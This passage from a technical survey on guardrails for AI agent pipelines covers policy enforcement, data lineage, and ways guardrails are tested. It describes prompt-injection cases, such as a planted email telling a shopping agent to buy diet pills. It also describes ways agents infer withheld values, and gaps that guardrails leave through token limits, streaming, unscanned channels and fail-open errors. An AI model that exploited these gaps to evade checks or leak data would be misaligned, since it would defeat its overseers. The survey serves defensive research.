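Passant supports most ordinary queries, including those that join tables or calculate totals. It doesn't yet support queries whose answers can shrink when someone adds data, such as a request for all customers who have never complained. It also doesn't support recursive queries or window functions, which calculate things like running totals. A company would have to block these queries or find another way to check them.

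Passant also checks each query separately. In the example above, it withheld the travel total because only Ben had travelled. If the agent then asks for the total of all receipts, Passant releases the answer, $360, because it covers two users. Subtracting the office and meal totals leaves $90, the withheld travel total. Ang and colleagues describe the same problem with two department totals, one of which leaves out a single employee. Agents can also infer hidden values from row counts, as in the tests of tool-boundary rules.

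Data can also lose its connection to a policy between queries. In DAPLab's example, an agent copies receipts into an intermediate table and later creates expenses from the copy. The second query doesn't read the receipts table, so the meal rule doesn't apply to it. The grounding rule would stop that query because it requires a receipt as a source, but a company with only the meal rule would not be protected.

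*FactGate* (Wu, 2026) gives each approved task a budget of distinct facts that its queries may use or reveal. Queries by any agents to which the task delegates work count against the same budget, but reading the same fact again does not. Once the budget runs out, the system withholds further results. This limits how much an agent can collect by splitting one large request into many small ones.

The budget doesn't limit what the agent can infer. With the default settings, an agent could find a hidden 64-bit number by asking 64 times whether the number is above or below a chosen value. FactGate's queries also took 22 to 144 times as long as direct ones, and it accepted only 55% of 40 test queries written by a language model.

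### Mistakes in the policy

A database enforces a faulty policy as reliably as a correct one. Because receipt categories are often messy, one version of the meal policy in Summers's paper uses a language model to check whether a receipt is for a meal. As printed, the constraint holds if the deducted share is at most 50% or if the model returns "yes", which should be "no". This would allow a full deduction for every meal and limit the deduction for office supplies to half.

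A policy can also be correct but incomplete. The grounding rule checks that the expense and the receipt have the same number, but it doesn't compare their costs. If the agent recorded the $120 dinner as $1,200, the expense would still pass, so the company would need another constraint to compare the costs.

The published privacy rule exempts users with administrator rights. In the paper's worked example, the agent inherits those rights from its user, so the rule doesn't restrict it at all. Because companies often give agents broad credentials, an exemption meant for a few administrators could cover every agent in the pipeline.

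### Applying the rules to an agent's tool calls

A rule inside one database can't control an agent's other actions, such as sending emails, buying goods or editing files. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends the method by treating the agent's whole run as a database. Each tool has one table for its inputs and another for its outputs. When the agent proposes a call, the system treats it as a new row in the input table and checks the policies before the tool runs.

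Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder a T-shirt they bought last month. While looking in the mailbox for a login code, the agent reads an email with instructions to buy diet pills. The call to add the pills to the cart looks like any other purchase. The system blocks it because the policy requires the product number to match that of the T-shirt in the user's order history.

The system can't follow a value through the model's reasoning, so it compares the values that go in with those that come out. After blocking a call, it gives the agent the rule the call violated, an explanation and the tables that contain acceptable values. The agent must then write its next attempt as a database query, which shows where each value comes from.

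The researchers tested this with five open-weight models. The table gives the average change in percentage points compared with no defence:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, office tasks | 560 | −23.7 | +12.7 |
| AgentDyn, shopping, coding and daily life | 560 | −40.9 | +6.5 |
| AgentLeak, private data | 2,000 | −66.9 | Not measured |
| WildClawBench, safety tasks | 10 | −25 | +8 |

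The WildClawBench result is weak evidence, because the benchmark has only ten tasks and one of the five models couldn't operate the software. On AgentDyn, the researchers also compared the system with nine other defences, using Qwen3 235B. Only their system combined high task success (61%) with low attack success (0%). Six of the others, including Progent and the detector PIGuard, had low rates of both. The remaining three, including Prompt Guard 2, performed about the same as having no defence.

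The explanations account for the gain in completed tasks. When the system ended the run at the first violation, task success on AgentDyn fell by 36.2 points. When the system told the agent only that it had violated a security policy, task success fell by 10.5 points. With the full explanation, it rose by 6.5 points. Attack success was close to zero in all three versions, so the explanations did little to stop attacks but helped agents recover after a violation.

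Some of this protection still depends on a language model's judgement. In AgentDyn, the text an agent needs and the planted instruction can be in the same document, so a rule about sources can't separate them. The system therefore uses a model to check whether the text contains instructions aimed at the agent. The researchers tested attacks that were fixed in advance. They left out closed frontier models because these already resisted every such attack, apparently after training on similar ones, so the results don't show whether the system would make those models safer.

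### Policies written by a model

Writing policies for thousands of tasks by hand would take too long, so Summers and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write them. They corrected the policies for ten tasks and used some of them as examples for the rest. The model received the user's request and a description of every tool. It wrote 3 to 12 policies for each shopping task.

For the request "Please buy a smart watch for me", it wrote six rules. Five blocked all web browsing, web forms, emails, money transfers and password changes. The sixth allowed the agent to add a product to the cart only if its number appeared in search results about smart watches.

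The researchers told the model to write no policy for web visits unless the request named a site, so the ban on web browsing contradicts their instructions. The ban does no harm if the shop's search tool is enough, but it would stop an agent that needed to read a review or follow a confirmation link. The researchers acknowledge that some generated policies are too strict and others too loose. On AgentDojo, for example, Kimi K2.5 completed fewer tasks with the policies than without them.

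The published AgentLeak policy blocks an answer that contains an exact copy of a protected value, such as a diagnosis, but it would allow an answer that described the same illness in other words.

### Restrictions that stay with stored results

Agents often store query results so that others can reuse them, but the access rules on the original columns don't automatically apply to the stored results. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) gives the example of a finance agent that uses people's incomes to count high-value customers. A marketing agent with no right to use income data can retrieve the stored count, which contains no incomes, and benefit from a calculation it could not have run itself.

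Their system stores each result with its lineage, a list of the tables, columns and filters that produced it. When another agent asks for the result, the system applies this test:

sensitive columns used ⊆ columns the agent may read

If the marketing agent is not allowed to read incomes, the test fails. The system then tries older versions of the same figure, starting with the most recent. If none passes, the agent has to calculate a new version from columns it is allowed to use.

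Sangaraju and Vissa simulated several departments sharing a memory. The lineage test reduced the leak rate to zero, from 18.8% with a simple set of tables and 25.5% with the TPC-H tables. This result follows from the design as long as the lineage is complete. With the test, agents reused stored results for about 82% of requests instead of 96%, so they ran roughly 13 or 14 more queries per 100 requests.

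The guarantee weakens quickly when the lineage has gaps. When the system recorded half of the columns, the leak rate on the simple tables was 16.3%, almost as high as with no test. Leaks stopped once it recorded 75% of the columns in the simple tables and 90% in TPC-H. These thresholds come from simulated requests, and in real data even a single unrecorded column could be sensitive.

A program can extract the lineage from each query automatically, so the agent doesn't have to report it. A trial of this with a real agent and four departments had no leaks, but it covered only nine exchanges.

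Automatic extraction can also miss columns. If a query reads from a view (a saved query that behaves like a table), the program may record the view's name but not the income column behind it. Stored procedures, which are programs inside the database, can hide columns in the same way. A risk score calculated from income causes a similar problem if nobody has recorded where the score came from.

The method works better for the numbers in the ticket pipeline's digest than for its ticket summaries. A count of complaints comes from a query that a program can analyse. When the summary agent summarises a ticket, no query shows which facts from the customer's record are in the text. The company could treat the summary as derived from every column the agent had read, but this would also withhold many harmless summaries from agents that need them.

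## Paths the guardrail does not see and failures of the guardrail itself

When a stored result's lineage is incomplete, data can leak even if the rule that checks it is correct. Any guardrail can fail in a similar way if it never runs on some of the data, checks only part of a text, or breaks down and lets everything through. A company can also wrongly believe that it has complete mediation, meaning that every call and response passes through the guardrail.

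### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is an AI assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. A company can label emails "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from using them. The guardrail only has to read the label, not judge the text. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows the policy working normally. Asked about a fictitious "Project Bunny", Copilot replied that it had found an email but couldn't disclose the content because of its label.

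From at least 21 January 2026, however, Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such policies. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in its advisory that let Copilot pick up items in those two folders, and gave no further detail. Other folders don't appear to have been affected. But TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out that sent emails presumably gave Copilot whole threads, including messages from other people.

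| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the problem, according to Office365ITPros |
| 3 February | Microsoft issues an advisory and starts deploying a fix |
| 10 February | Microsoft says the fix is still rolling out and expects to finish by 24 February |
| 18 February | Microsoft says it is contacting some of the affected users |
| 19 February | Microsoft is still monitoring the fix as it reaches the remaining systems |

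Microsoft began repairing the fault within three hours of logging it, according to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, but took much longer to detect it. Microsoft later dated the problem to 21 January, 13 days before the advisory. The Stack could not establish whether that was when the fault began or when users first complained, in which case the fault could have begun earlier.

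Microsoft told The Stack that the fault had not given anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Copilot had returned content from emails that the user had written. Microsoft said its access controls had remained intact, but Copilot should have excluded the protected emails. It said it had deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers.

The statement addresses who could read the summaries, but the policy was also supposed to keep Copilot from processing the emails. This would matter more in a pipeline of agents, where someone other than the email's author may read the result. For example, if the summary agent in the ticket pipeline read a support manager's confidential draft, its content could end up in a digest for every manager.

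Microsoft announced a separate extension of label enforcement on 19 February. According to its *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), the policy had worked only for files in Microsoft's cloud storage services, SharePoint and OneDrive, because the software looked up each label using the file's web address. It couldn't find the label of a file on a user's own computer. After the change, Word, Excel and PowerPoint pass the label on directly, wherever the file is stored. Microsoft planned to begin the rollout in mid-April and finish by May 2026.

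This extension applied the same rule to more files without companies having to change their policies, so an administrator could not have judged the rule's coverage from the rule alone. When Microsoft (2025) announced the email rule, it covered only emails sent on or after 1 January 2025, regardless of how confidential older emails were.

### Checks that cover only part of the data

Some guardrails run on every item but don't check all of it. Since August 2026, Google Cloud's screening service, Model Armor, has accepted up to 65,536 tokens when looking for prompt injection (*Model Armor release notes*, 2026). It scans only the first 256 web addresses in a text. A customer could innocently exceed the token limit by attaching a long server log to a ticket.

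According to Google Cloud, a filter that finds a violation in an over-long text reports a match. If it finds nothing, it reports that it skipped the check, rather than no match. A pipeline that blocks only matches would then let the ticket through as if it were clean. A safer pipeline would split the text into shorter pieces or hold it for review.

Streaming can also prevent a guardrail from checking a model's answer. Many applications stream answers, showing them piece by piece as the model generates them. TrueFoundry's *Guardrails for Agents*, the documentation of a gateway for agent traffic, warns that its output guardrails need the complete text and therefore skip streamed answers. It recommends turning streaming off when an agent will use the answer to call a tool.

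A guardrail may also check only some kinds of traffic. LiteLLM is a gateway that sends companies' requests to language models and lets the companies attach guardrails from several suppliers. LiteLLM's *lakera ai* lists tool calls and messages between agents as outside the verified coverage of one such guardrail. TrueFoundry checks calls to models and tools, but lists checks on messages to and from an agent behind its gateway as a future feature. A company that attached either guardrail to the ticket pipeline would need another way to check what the cleaning agent sends to the summary agent.

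### Logs, memory and messages between agents

A filter on the final answer misses data in agents' memory and their messages to one another. *AgentLeak* (2026), the benchmark used to test *MAS-Guard*, includes these among seven channels through which data can leak. Both stay inside the system, where controls at its boundary don't apply. Lahjouji and Colaco report that AgentLeak found much more exposure across the whole system than in the final output alone. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* warns that audit logs are another gap.

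Suppose a filter masks a customer's phone number in the ticket pipeline's digest. By then, the cleaning agent has already sent the number to the summary agent and saved it in memory, and the pipeline has logged both steps. The managers see a masked number, but an engineer investigating a fault can read the original in the log, and another agent can retrieve it from memory weeks later while working on a different ticket.

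AWS recommends sending every output through the same filter before it reaches a user, another agent, memory or a log. It suggests masking most personal data and blocking passwords and private keys. But some agents need the real values, and AWS warns that people will work around a filter that masks too much. The filter may therefore need different rules for each destination.

Memory needs particular care because a product may store the same conversation in more than one form. By default, AWS's memory service removes personal data from the long-term records it extracts, but its short-term memory keeps the original text. A company whose rules forbid storing personal data in any form has to filter the text before saving it. In their survey, Lahjouji and Colaco found no control that deletes data an agent has already written to memory or withdraws access to it. A filter installed after a leak would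 therefore leave the earlier copies in place.

The guardrail's own logs could also leak sensitive data if they include the text it masked. AWS advises companies to log the type of data, the action taken and the destination. An auditor can use those details to find patterns without seeing the masked text.

### When the guardrail breaks

A guardrail can also fail to reach a decision, for example because its service is down, it runs out of time or its model returns an unreadable answer. A guardrail that fails open then lets the data or action through unchecked, while one that fails closed causes the pipeline to stop it.

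Take the earlier detector with 82% recall and 1% false alarms, screening 100,000 tool outputs of which 100 carry planted instructions. If it is unavailable for a random 1% of the outputs, it leaves about 1,000 unchecked, and on average one of these carries planted instructions:

| | Works throughout | Fails open | Fails closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions that reach an agent | 18 | 19 | 18 |
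| Harmless outputs stopped | 999 | 989 | 1,988 |

Failing open adds about one miss, while failing closed nearly doubles the number of harmless outputs that the pipeline stops. TrueFoundry notes that one blocked step can make an agent's whole chain of steps fail, so the disruption could be larger than the table shows. The pipeline can reduce the disruption by holding tickets until the detector recovers. An hour's delay is usually acceptable for a complaint, but not for a report of a stolen credit card.

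The case for failing open is weaker for a personal-data filter, because most customer records contain a name or an address, whereas planted instructions are rare. If the filter failed open for 1,000 records, it would expose personal data in most of them.

The table also assumes that failures do not depend on what the outputs contain. If certain tickets overload the detector, an attacker who writes such tickets could get them all past a detector that fails open. The average miss rate would then be a poor measure of the risk.

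Products let companies choose whether a guardrail fails closed, blocking items it cannot check, or fails open, letting them through. The defaults differ, even within one gateway. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a guardrail that fails closed unless the company changes a setting. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes one that fails open by default and logs that the check did not respond. The company can use the log to find the unchecked items and screen them later.

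One product may have different defaults for different failures. Fiddler has a guardrail that blocks requests if the gateway can't reach its service, but lets them through if the service is running and one of its internal checks fails. A company that tested the guardrail only by disconnecting the service could wrongly conclude that it always fails closed.

TrueFoundry offers three guardrail settings. "Enforce" blocks violations and also blocks when the guardrail itself fails, "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks only violations, and "Audit" only records them. TrueFoundry recommends starting with "Audit", moving to "Enforce But Ignore On Error" for most checks, and reserving "Enforce" for strict requirements such as those on personal data. Cisco's *Fail modes* recommends failing open on developers' laptops and failing closed on production systems with strict requirements.

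These settings work only if the software recognises that a check has failed. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) lists fail-open handling among ten recurring patterns that explain 99% of the gaps it found in programs that use language models. In one command-line agent, an optional policy checker asks a model whether a proposed tool call is allowed. If the check fails, the surrounding code reports an ordinary approval, so the error never reaches two later guards that would block the call.

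### Why other agents may not catch the problem

*Aligning AI Teams* suggests that the working agents often won't notice what the guardrail missed. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, Srinivasan and colleagues used a language model to read the transcripts of each run and record whether any agent had tested the finished software on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than a single agent. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the software, even when they saw a problem that they would have fixed if working alone.

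Across five Claude models, the software built by single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the teams' software. The researchers then adjusted statistically for whether the agents had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. If these behaviours explained the difference, it should shrink:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | After adjusting for testing, finding and fixing |
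|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

Most of the safety lead's benefit disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that the lead helped by getting the team to test and repair the whole system. The specification's benefit hardly changes. The specification didn't make agents test more, and the researchers infer that it made them more cautious in their own parts of the system. A written policy for the ticket pipeline might similarly make each agent more careful without leading any of them to check the logs.

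Having agents review each other's work was less reliable than having a safety lead. On some teams, a reviewer had to approve every part of the software, and some reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither kind of review consistently brought the teams up to the level of a single agent.

The explanation is uncertain. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The pattern was also weaker in a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. The teams scored 3 to 17 points lower than single agents, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

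### A policy for the whole workflow

Even an agent responsible for the whole pipeline would need a policy that covers the whole pipeline. In their June 2026 survey, Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that there is not yet a way to state a privacy policy for an agent's entire workflow and guarantee its enforcement from end to end. Such a policy would have to specify who may receive the data, for what purpose and with whose consent, across many steps and systems. Researchers also haven't settled whether to enforce it at each query, tool call or memory write, or along the data's whole path.

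The hardest part is combining protections that work separately. In the ticket pipeline, an access rule may let the cleaning agent read a customer's payment history to check a date. A memory filter that looks only for passwords then lets the agent save the history. A week later, another agent retrieves it and sends it to the summary agent in a permitted message format. Every check applied its rule correctly, but the summary agent now has data it was not supposed to receive.

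Some protections can be combined across steps. Differential privacy, for example, sets a mathematical limit on how much published statistics reveal about any one person, and that limit can cover a series of releases. But Lahjouji and Colaco found no method for combining differential privacy, an access decision and a protection on document searches into one guarantee for a whole task.

They recommend information-flow control as the most useful single addition. It labels data and tracks the label through tool calls and memory, so a later check can still identify a sentence as coming from the payment history. It is the only mechanism in their comparison that addresses both the leaks that build up over several steps and the inferences that someone draws over a session. FORGE, described earlier, tracks data in a similar way.

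Lahjouji and Colaco also found no agreed definition of what evidence would prove that an agent had followed a policy. If a regulator asked whether any payment history had reached the digest, the company could produce a log from every check but would have no standard for deciding whether those logs were enough.

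## How guardrails are tested

There is no agreed standard of evidence, so each company has to decide which tests justify trusting a guardrail. Some published tests check a single rule, while others send marked data through a whole pipeline. A guardrail can pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, a masking rule may pass its own test but never run on the messages that a cleaning agent sends to a summary agent.

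### Testing the rules, and testing the tests

A conformance test compares what a program does with what its specification requires. Millstone and colleagues built a conformance suite for OBPE, Redpanda's proxy between agents and tools, and required the code to pass before they tested any agents. The suite covers 25 obligations in a grid of 352 cells. People wrote the expected results for complete requests and responses, including ones that fail. Other tests change the order of the rules or add a restriction, then check that the agent hasn't gained any access.

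In the ticket pipeline, a conformance test might request 500 tickets when the policy allows 100. A simulated database would ignore the limit and return all 500, and the proxy would pass only if it removed the extra 400.

A test suite whose checks never fail would give the same clean report as a good one. Testers can tell the two apart with mutation testing, in which they deliberately add a fault to the code and rerun the suite. The suite catches the fault if at least one check fails. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no check could detect them. Testers call these changes equivalent and leave them out of the suite's score.

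OBPE's suite caught all 20 non-equivalent faults in individual stages and all three that changed the behaviour of the full pipeline. Two other changes were equivalent on the grid, meaning that no cell showed a difference, but a case outside the grid still might.

The faults can also be in how agents work together. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) lists faults such as handing work to the wrong agent, swapping two agents' prompts and silently relaxing a restriction during a policy change. In a test copy of the ticket pipeline, a company could give the summary agent access to payment histories and see whether any check fails.

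Mutation testing sometimes exposes a gap the developers had missed. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system in which several language models turn written policies into access rules and a program then checks the result. The researchers introduced eight kinds of fault. At first the checking program missed every fault of one kind, but it caught them all after the researchers repaired it.

A good score may be weak evidence if the developers chose the faults. Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, studied checks on the part of a chat program that rebuilds a conversation from incoming events. Their suite of eleven checks passed a correct version of the program and failed a version with six defects. Developers often stop testing at that point. But when Xu and Tao removed only the code that recognises repeated events, all eleven checks still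 passed, because another safeguard rejected the repeated events in the tests for having out-of-date sequence numbers.

A fault in the ticket pipeline could go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose one rule removes the field that contains an API key, and another masks anything that looks like a key. If the first rule breaks, a test that checks only for leaked keys will still pass because the second rule masks the key.

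Xu and Tao added a twelfth check, froze the suite, and ran it once against ten faults specified by someone who had not designed or seen the test inputs. It caught five. Three of the missed faults had no effect on any of the suite's inputs. The other two corrupted the program's internal state but did not change any output that the checks examined. New inputs exposed all five missed faults, although by then Xu and Tao knew which faults they were looking for. The result shows that a suite can pass its developers' own validation and still have large gaps. The 50% catch rate is not an estimate for ordinary faults, because the outsider had picked difficult ones.

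Rule tests also cover only the routes that the testers know about. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a system that checks whether every listed route to an action passes through a guardrail. The system rejected all 24 deliberately faulty configurations, including five with an added route around the guardrail. The paper notes that this doesn't prove the list matches the routes in a real installation. OBPE's test suite similarly didn't cover the fault in the simulated database that affected 116 of the agent trials.

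### Records and judges as the standard of truth

An outcome test runs agents with and without a guardrail and counts the violations. To decide whether a violation happened, testers can use recorded events, the final state of the system, or assessments by people or a language model.

Recorded events are the best evidence of facts such as which data reached an agent or which change took effect. A program's own report of success is weaker evidence. In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026), researchers forced a system to stop mid-task and recover. The system reported success in all 60 runs, so the researchers had to count separately how many times each action had taken effect.

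Records can't show whether an answer reveals a secret in different words, so Millstone and colleagues used two language models to judge that. The records still took precedence on any recorded fact. The judges agreed on whether there had been a disclosure in 94.5% of answers, but most answers disclosed nothing. Agreement was 96.9% for answers without a disclosure and only 73.3% for answers with one.

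High agreement can even be close to what chance would produce. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a coded check with a language model on 1,917 records of agents' work. Both had to decide whether the evidence supported the agent's answer. The code said yes for 20.9% of the records and the model for 6.4%, and they agreed on 77.6%. If each had said yes at random at those rates, they would still have agreed about 75.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance two raters achieve:

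kappa = (0.776 − 0.754) ÷ (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so the two methods were measuring largely different things.

The direction of a judge's errors matters as well. For *PROBE* (2026), two of the researchers read cases in which an agent might have broken one of four policies, and compared their labels with those of a language model:

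| | People found a violation | People found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model found a violation | 38 | 121 | 159 |
| Model found none | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 42 | 165 | 207 |

The model caught 38 of the 42 violations, but fewer than a quarter of its alarms were correct. A company that relied on it would have reported a violation rate of 77%, while people put the rate at 20%. The company might then have rejected a guardrail that was working fairly well.

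A judge can also miss violations if it sees only an agent's final reply, as *trajectory-judge* (2026) points out. If the cleaning agent reads a forbidden payment history and then sends an ordinary reply, the reply contains no sign of the violation. Coded checks on the full record can be wrong too. In the same study, a rule that required tools in a fixed order caught all 50 cases in which an agent had used the wrong tool, with no false alarms on clean test runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the study's other rules had passed, since an agent may reach a correct result with a different sequence of tools.

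*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of their task, combines both methods. If M is 1 when code confirms a violation, and J is 1 when the judge finds one, the result is:

violation = M + (1 − M) × J

The judge can add violations that the code missed, but it can't cancel one the code has confirmed. It must identify the tool call and the limit the call crossed for every violation it reports. The formula doesn't remove the judge's false alarms, so someone still has to check a sample of its verdicts against human ones.

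### Violations that pass and harm that follows

The rate at which violations pass a guardrail can differ greatly from the rate at which they cause harm. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, measured both. They used simulated household robots, which receive instructions in plain language and act on them. Attackers disguised 300 dangerous instructions, such as ones that would start a fire, in five different ways. The researchers defined two rates:

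- bypass rate = unsafe runs in which the guardrail never stepped in ÷ all unsafe runs
- harm rate = unsafe runs in which the harmful result happened ÷ all unsafe runs

These are the averages over the five kinds of attack, with GPT-4o controlling the robot:

| Guardrail | Bypass rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 47.7% |
| RoboGuard | 82.1% | 23.9% |
| AgentSpec | 80.5% | 35.6% |
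| Llama Guard 3 Vision, checking the text of the instruction | 40.0% | 20.1% |
| MADRA | 22.1% | 13.4% |
| RoboSafe | 7.2% | 5.8% |

More than half of the attacks failed even without a guardrail, because the robot refused or couldn't complete the action. A low harm rate may therefore be due as much to the agent as to the guardrail. If a company installs an agent that follows instructions better, the harm rate could rise even though the guardrail hasn't changed.

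RoboGuard and AgentSpec missed about the same share of attacks, but fewer of RoboGuard's misses seem to have ended in harm. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's ability to make the robot plan again. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their definition of a bypass, in which the guardrail never intervenes. It would make sense if they counted a run as a bypass when RoboGuard rejected one plan and then accepted another.

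Harm can also occur even when a guardrail blocks an action. For one kind of attack, RoboSafe's harm rate was 4.35%, slightly above its bypass rate of 4.01%. RoboSafe checks each action just before the robot performs it, so earlier actions in the plan may already have done the damage. In the ticket pipeline, a guardrail might block the fifth forbidden update after the database agent has already made four.

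Under a privacy rule, the harm may occur as soon as the guardrail lets a forbidden action through. If the policy forbids the summary agent from seeing a diagnosis, the agent violates it by reading the diagnosis, even if the digest leaves it out. For forbidden deletions, the company may care more about how often they cause harm than how often the guardrail lets them through, because the database might refuse the command or someone might restore the data.

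RoboSafe had the best results against attacks in the table and would have ranked first in a benchmark that reported only those. But it also blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11% of safe tasks, compared with 65% without a guardrail. When Wang and colleagues averaged five measures of safety, usefulness and speed, RoboSafe came last. A version of Llama Guard ranked first despite missing 40% of attacks, so the average is a poor guide for a company that can't tolerate many misses.

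For tasks that had a list of harmful states, the researchers compared the final state of the simulated house with that list. For other tasks, GPT-4o judged whether harm had occurred. GPT-4o also controlled the robot, so some of these results depend on its assessment of its own actions.

Company tests can confuse the guardrail's contribution with the model's in the same way. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* tests a company chatbot on 215 conversations. The reported share of policy violations detected rises from 75% with no guardrail to 98.9% with three, so the guardrails added about 24 percentage points. The reported share must include violations that the chatbot avoided on its own, because the 75% was recorded with no guardrail to detect any.

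### An audit of police reports

Test sets written for testing guardrails often leave out the oddities of real documents. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested redaction on real police reports. California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a report with names, mentions of race and descriptions of skin colour removed. The researchers developed bc2, which uses GPT-4.1 to remove these details, as well as locations and some other physical descriptions. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

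The researchers filed 819 public records requests and received 4,879 reports from 239 jurisdictions in 42 states. The reports ranged from 1 to 168 pages and included scans and handwritten statements. For the main test, the researchers excluded narratives of fewer than 250 words, which often contain no names, and reports in which an agency had already blacked out details, which would have made every tool look better. This left 1,067 reports from 88 jurisdictions. The results therefore apply to longer, unmasked reports, which are harder to redact.

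A report counted as a failure if a single item remained, even in a narrative of 10,000 words:

| Tool | Reports with at least one name left |
|---|---|
| None | 97.8% |
| Microsoft Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| OpenAI GABRIEL, using GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2, before validation | 11.1% |
| bc2, after validation | 2.1% |

A filter can produce figures like these even when its recall for individual names is good. If misses are independent, a filter with 94% recall leaves at least one name in about 71% of reports that contain 20 names.

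The audit also helped the researchers improve bc2. Before validation, bc2 left at least one item it was meant to remove in 30.0% of reports. It had missed abbreviations that combine race and sex, such as "W/F", and foreign-language text that could indicate someone's ethnicity. After the researchers revised its instructions, the failure rate fell to 6.7%, or 3.3% when counting only the three types of information that the law requires prosecutors to remove.

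Walia and colleagues warn that the final rates may be too low, because they used the same reports to find the errors and to measure the improvement. The comparison with other tools also favors the final version of bc2, since nobody had adjusted those tools to this sample. Comparing them with bc2 before validation is fairer, and that version still missed names in about half as many reports as GABRIEL. Testing the final version on new reports would give a better estimate of its failure rate.

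The reference labels are another source of uncertainty. Nobody could read 24,947 pages for every version of the software, so another language model, GPT-5.5, looked for missed items. A person checked 103 reports, and the researchers used those labels to correct statistically for GPT-5.5's errors. Each checked report represents others like it. For example, a long report had a 0.7% chance of selection, so an error in one counts as an error in about 140.

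The person checked 78 short reports and 25 long ones, but the main test excluded short reports, so at most 25 of the checked reports could have belonged to it. The low failure rates for bc2 therefore depend heavily on GPT-5.5 making similar errors in the reports nobody checked. The researchers say that many of the remaining failures are borderline, such as the name of a county or a motorway, so the model may also have been too strict.

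User feedback alone would have made bc2 look more accurate. Prosecutors' offices flagged incomplete redaction in 0.698% of the reports it had processed, although those were different reports and probably involved earlier versions of the software. People deciding a case may not notice every leftover name or take the time to report it.

The audit also tested whether the legal rule achieves its purpose. The researchers had a language model rate the clues to race in 1,445 reports. They then measured how well a statistical model could use those clues to tell reports about white suspects from reports about other suspects in the same county. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The score was 0.821 with all the clues, 0.702 without the clues the law covers, and 0.627 without the clues bc2 targets. It was 0.529 with only basic facts a prosecutor would have to know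 anyway.

By this measure, even perfect redaction under the law leaves a good deal of information about race in a report. Removing locations and more physical descriptions eliminates about 43% of the information that remains above the basic level. The researchers removed the clues from the statistical model rather than from the reports, so this tests the rules and not how well the software applies them. A company could test its own masking policy in a similar way by measuring how often someone can identify customers from perfectly masked tickets.

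### Attackers who adapt

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the protected system responds and changes approach. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, so they are useful for comparing two versions of a guardrail, but they overestimate how well a guardrail will withstand a determined attacker.

Suppose a guardrail catches 95% of the attacks on a public list. An attacker who has the list can run it against the same product, find the 5% that pass and use only those. The attacker can also try attacks that aren't on the list. The guardrail's recall against this attacker can't be higher than 95%, and it may be far lower. In other words, recall on the list is an upper bound:

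recall against the attacker's best choice ≤ average recall on the list

*AutoDojo* (2026) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) both report that defences that were strong against fixed attacks have failed against adaptive ones.

The bound assumes that the attacker can use the listed attacks. In a few of *AutoDojo*'s tests, adaptive attacks succeeded less often than fixed ones because the benchmark required every adaptive attack to differ from the originals.

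Some guardrails are also credited with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. In *AutoDojo*, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any guardrail added to that agent would appear to stop nearly every attack. Testers can detect this by always including a run without the guardrail.

In an adaptive test, the attacker can fail for reasons unrelated to the guardrail's strength. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training agents to resist planted instructions, tested its own system with an automated attacker. The attacker got no useful feedback, so it could not improve its attacks. The paper does not count this as evidence of security and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

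*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that a failed attack is better evidence that a guardrail is strong when the attacker succeeds much more often against weak guardrails than against strong ones. If an attacker beats 90% of weak guardrails and 10% of strong ones, a failure is nine times as likely with a strong guardrail as with a weak one (90% compared with 10%). If the attacker beats 85% of strong guardrails instead, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely (15% compared with 10%).

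A company can get a rough idea of how capable its test attacker is by first running it against a deliberately weakened guardrail. If the attacker can't beat that one either, its failure against the real guardrail is very little evidence that the real one works. The results of even a good adaptive test apply only to attackers with similar skill, information and time.

### Following data along the whole path

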